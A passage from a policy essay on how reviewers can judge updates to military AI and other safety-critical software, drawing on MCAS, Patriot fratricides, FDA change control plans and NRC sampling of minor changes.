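In one of the incidents, an operator approved a recommendation to fire without independently checking the information, and the missiles killed a US Navy pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the incidents, later wrote that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Army's manual came to require operators to engage aircraft manually, though crews typically still use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Developers should therefore assume that a human veto will stop only the share of wrong recommendations that crews stop in realistic tests, and should repeat those tests when the time available, workload or traffic changes.

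### Small edits and large effects

One objection to applying the case to AI is that MCAS was conventional software. An engineer could read its 2.5-degree limit in the requirements, but a learned model has no such written limit. Breaking Defense points out that neural networks are opaque and unpredictable, unlike the more deterministic logic of flight controls. Developers can change millions of a model's parameters with little effect on its behavior, or change its behavior a great deal with a short edit to its instructions.

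The size of a software edit can be a poor guide to how much the output will change. Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. For its second version, its developers added a different type of neural network and three inputs: the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Yet Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* that the two versions gave the same answer for about 290 of 300 patients.

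This is a good reason not to classify updates by how much code or training has changed. It is a weaker objection to classifying them by what the system can do, in what situations and with whose help, because those questions are about behavior. But the developer of a learned model often cannot answer them by reading the design, and only tests can reveal whether a retrained model will act in more situations. Developers should therefore presume that retraining has widened a model's behavior until tests suggest otherwise, much as the international panel wanted the FAA to presume that a change affects the whole aircraft.

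The effects of MCAS were also harder to predict than the behavior of its code, because engineers could work out how the software would respond to a false reading but not how pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review distinguishes complicated systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, from complex ones, where a small cause can have a very large effect. It describes the aircraft alone as possibly just complicated, but the aircraft and its crew together as complex.

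Testing can also miss failures. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) argues from experience with self-driving cars that real-world tests are essential for finding hidden failures in AI weapons, and that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights. Boeing's simulator sessions support this argument because they left out the alarms that would accompany a real failure.

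### Hindsight and false alarms

The warning signs of 2016 look clearer now than they did at the time. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight also weakens their own argument. Full evidence that an organization is drifting toward disaster exists only after the disaster, and earlier signs of drift could equally mean that the organization is learning.

One partial test is to compare the dates of a company's policy changes with outside events. Rules that change after new safety information suggest learning, while rules that loosen in response to competitors suggest drift. A military program could check its criteria for retesting the same way, by asking whether they tend to loosen before delivery dates.

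Boeing could have answered the seven questions in 2016 without foreseeing a crash, because its engineers already had most of the relevant facts. In hindsight, it is easy to overlook the harmless changes that would have led to equally worrying answers, and nobody seems to have counted them.

That number determines whether the questions are worth asking. Suppose developers seriously misjudge one update in 200, and the questions flag that update along with a tenth of the other 199. Reviewers would have to examine about 21 updates to find the dangerous one. That is reasonable if each review takes a few days, but probably not if it takes months. A program could estimate its own figure by having people apply the questions to old updates without telling them which ones later caused trouble.

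### What outside reviewers can judge

Outside reviewers may understand a system less well than its developers do. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most advanced AI by building it, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies and the gap grows every year. A reviewer without that expertise may approve whatever the developer proposes, or demand tests that reveal nothing.

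This is a strong argument against asking outsiders to redo the developer's analysis. But a reviewer does not have to understand neural networks to ask how many operators took part in the test that produced the 1% figure, or how long they had to decide. Similarly, an outsider could have asked what evidence supported the four-second assumption without knowing much about flight controls.

Other questions require expertise, such as whether an old sensor is good enough for a new purpose. A reviewer who depends on the developer's description can also be misled, as the FAA was. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators who do not rely on the developer for access or money. For a secret weapon, the reviewer would probably have to be a government employee with clearance, the right to run the system and a different boss from the program manager.

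### The cost of reassessment

Nobody can fully reassess every release of software that changes every few weeks. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the military can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. Its proposed remedies include virtual copies of systems, AI-assisted tests and independent oversight.

The objection is correct, but a developer can do a partial reassessment. In the invented example, the most useful test would give operators 50 false proposals in exercises with the shorter veto time. If they still missed only 1% of false proposals, the chance of three or more misses would be about 1.4%. If they missed 20%, three or more misses would be almost certain. Fifty trials are easy to run, but they cover only one of the things that could have gone wrong.

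The seven questions can focus testing where it matters most, but the developer still answers them first. Medical regulators limit this kind of judgment by agreeing in advance on which changes a developer may make, and nuclear regulators check it by inspecting a sample of the changes that plants have approved for themselves.

### Limits agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for future changes when they apply to sell the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their expected effects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for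 Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan requires a new application, and that manufacturers should assess the planned changes both individually and together.

Under a plan of this kind, the company makes the decision before an update is ready for release, and someone outside the company has to agree to it. Such a plan would probably have caught the MCAS redesign. If Boeing and the FAA had agreed that MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only above 1.3 g, the March 2016 version would have broken both limits, regardless of how serious Boeing's engineers thought the hazard was.

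The FDA has also considered which baseline to use when a manufacturer gets a new device cleared by comparing it with one already on the market. The previous edition of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), states that the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the older device's change control plan. Otherwise, small losses could accumulate from one comparison to the next.

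Fibresolve's developers made their update under such a plan. Before testing both versions on the same 300 patients, they decided that the new one must be less than 10 percentage points worse than the version the FDA had authorized. The new version detected 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. Both improvements could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a loss of 10 points. The developers also kept the old model for patients whose lung capacity was unknown.

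The developers were right to compare the update with the authorized version. If they had compared each update only with the one before, four updates that each lost three points could all have passed, for a total loss of 12 points. Still, this is only one update, and its developers tested it themselves. A margin of 10 points also seems generous for software that detects fewer than half of all cases.

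There is little experience with these plans so far. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorized in 2024 had one. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a developer has defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague plan would let the developer decide what it covers, which the plan was supposed to prevent.

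For the invented defensive system, a plan might allow at most 0.03 false proposals an hour and require operators to miss no more than 2% of them. Each limit would have stopped one of the two changes. But an update that only just met both limits would cause 0.0006 wrongful engagements an hour, three times the original rate, so the plan should also limit the rate of wrongful engagements.

Weapons are harder to cover than medical devices. Fibresolve's developers had surgical tissue from almost 95% of the patients to help establish who had the disease, whereas an army may never learn for certain what it hit. A plan would also need an expiry date, because enemies change their tactics. Commanders would need an emergency route for updates, preferably with a deadline for testing them afterward.

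### Sampling the changes labeled minor

Operators of US nuclear plants make many changes without asking the NRC first. They screen each change to decide whether it needs a written evaluation, and use the evaluation to decide whether they need a license amendment. The NRC (2016) told its inspectors to examine some of these evaluations and some changes that operators had decided needed no evaluation, choosing both by safety significance, risk and complexity.

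The results are fairly encouraging. According to the NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019), inspectors examined 3,376 samples from 2013 to 2017 and made 94 findings, or about one for every 36 samples. All were at the lowest levels of seriousness.

These findings do not establish how often operators misclassify changes. The samples were not random, and until the end of 2016 the inspections also covered permanent modifications to the plants, so some findings probably concerned other mistakes. Inspectors in one of the NRC's four regions made findings in 4.6 to 5.8% of samples each year from 2013 to 2016, compared with 0.3 to 2.1% in another region. The gap may reflect differences between inspectors as well as between plants.

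The time inspectors have also seems to matter. For 2017 the NRC halved the resources for this inspection and moved plant modifications to another inspection. Findings fell from 26 to 6, and from 3.3% to 1.3% of samples. The NRC's regional staff blamed the shorter inspections, although the narrower scope may explain part of the drop.

A small sample can easily miss a rare but serious mistake. The 2025 inspection procedure required at least seven evaluations or screenings per site every four years. If a plant's staff make 200 changes in that time and misjudge one, a random sample of seven has a 3.5% chance of including the misjudged change.

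EFCOG's *Comprehensive USQ Process Assessments*, guidance from a group of US Energy Department contractors, suggests that reviewers can sample a smaller percentage of such decisions at a facility that makes 200 a year than at one that makes only a few. This is sensible for judging whether a facility generally classifies changes well, because the precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of samples. But the chance of catching one particular mistake in a random sample equals the share of decisions sampled, so reviewers who sample a smaller percentage are more likely to miss it.

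Inspectors are more likely to catch a misclassified change if they choose what to review by what the system does, not by how the developer rated it. MCAS would have been an obvious choice under this approach because it moved the largest control surface on the tail. For military AI, reviewers could examine every update that affects targeting or the operator's role, along with a random sample of the rest. Random sampling would also encourage developers to record their reasoning carefully, since any update might be checked.

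Checking a sample of minor updates need not take long. The NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) allots about five hours to review one screening. At that rate, a reviewer could check 20 of a program's 200 minor updates in 100 hours, though rerunning tests on an AI model would add time.

But such checks are easy to cut. The NRC's new procedure, in effect since July 2026, cut the team inspection from about 420 hours every four years to between 175 and 210 hours every three. The yearly average fell from about 105 hours to between 58 and 70, and the procedure no longer sets a minimum number of screenings. The Pentagon's independent test office lost about half its staff in 2025 and would probably need a separate budget to sample minor updates regularly.
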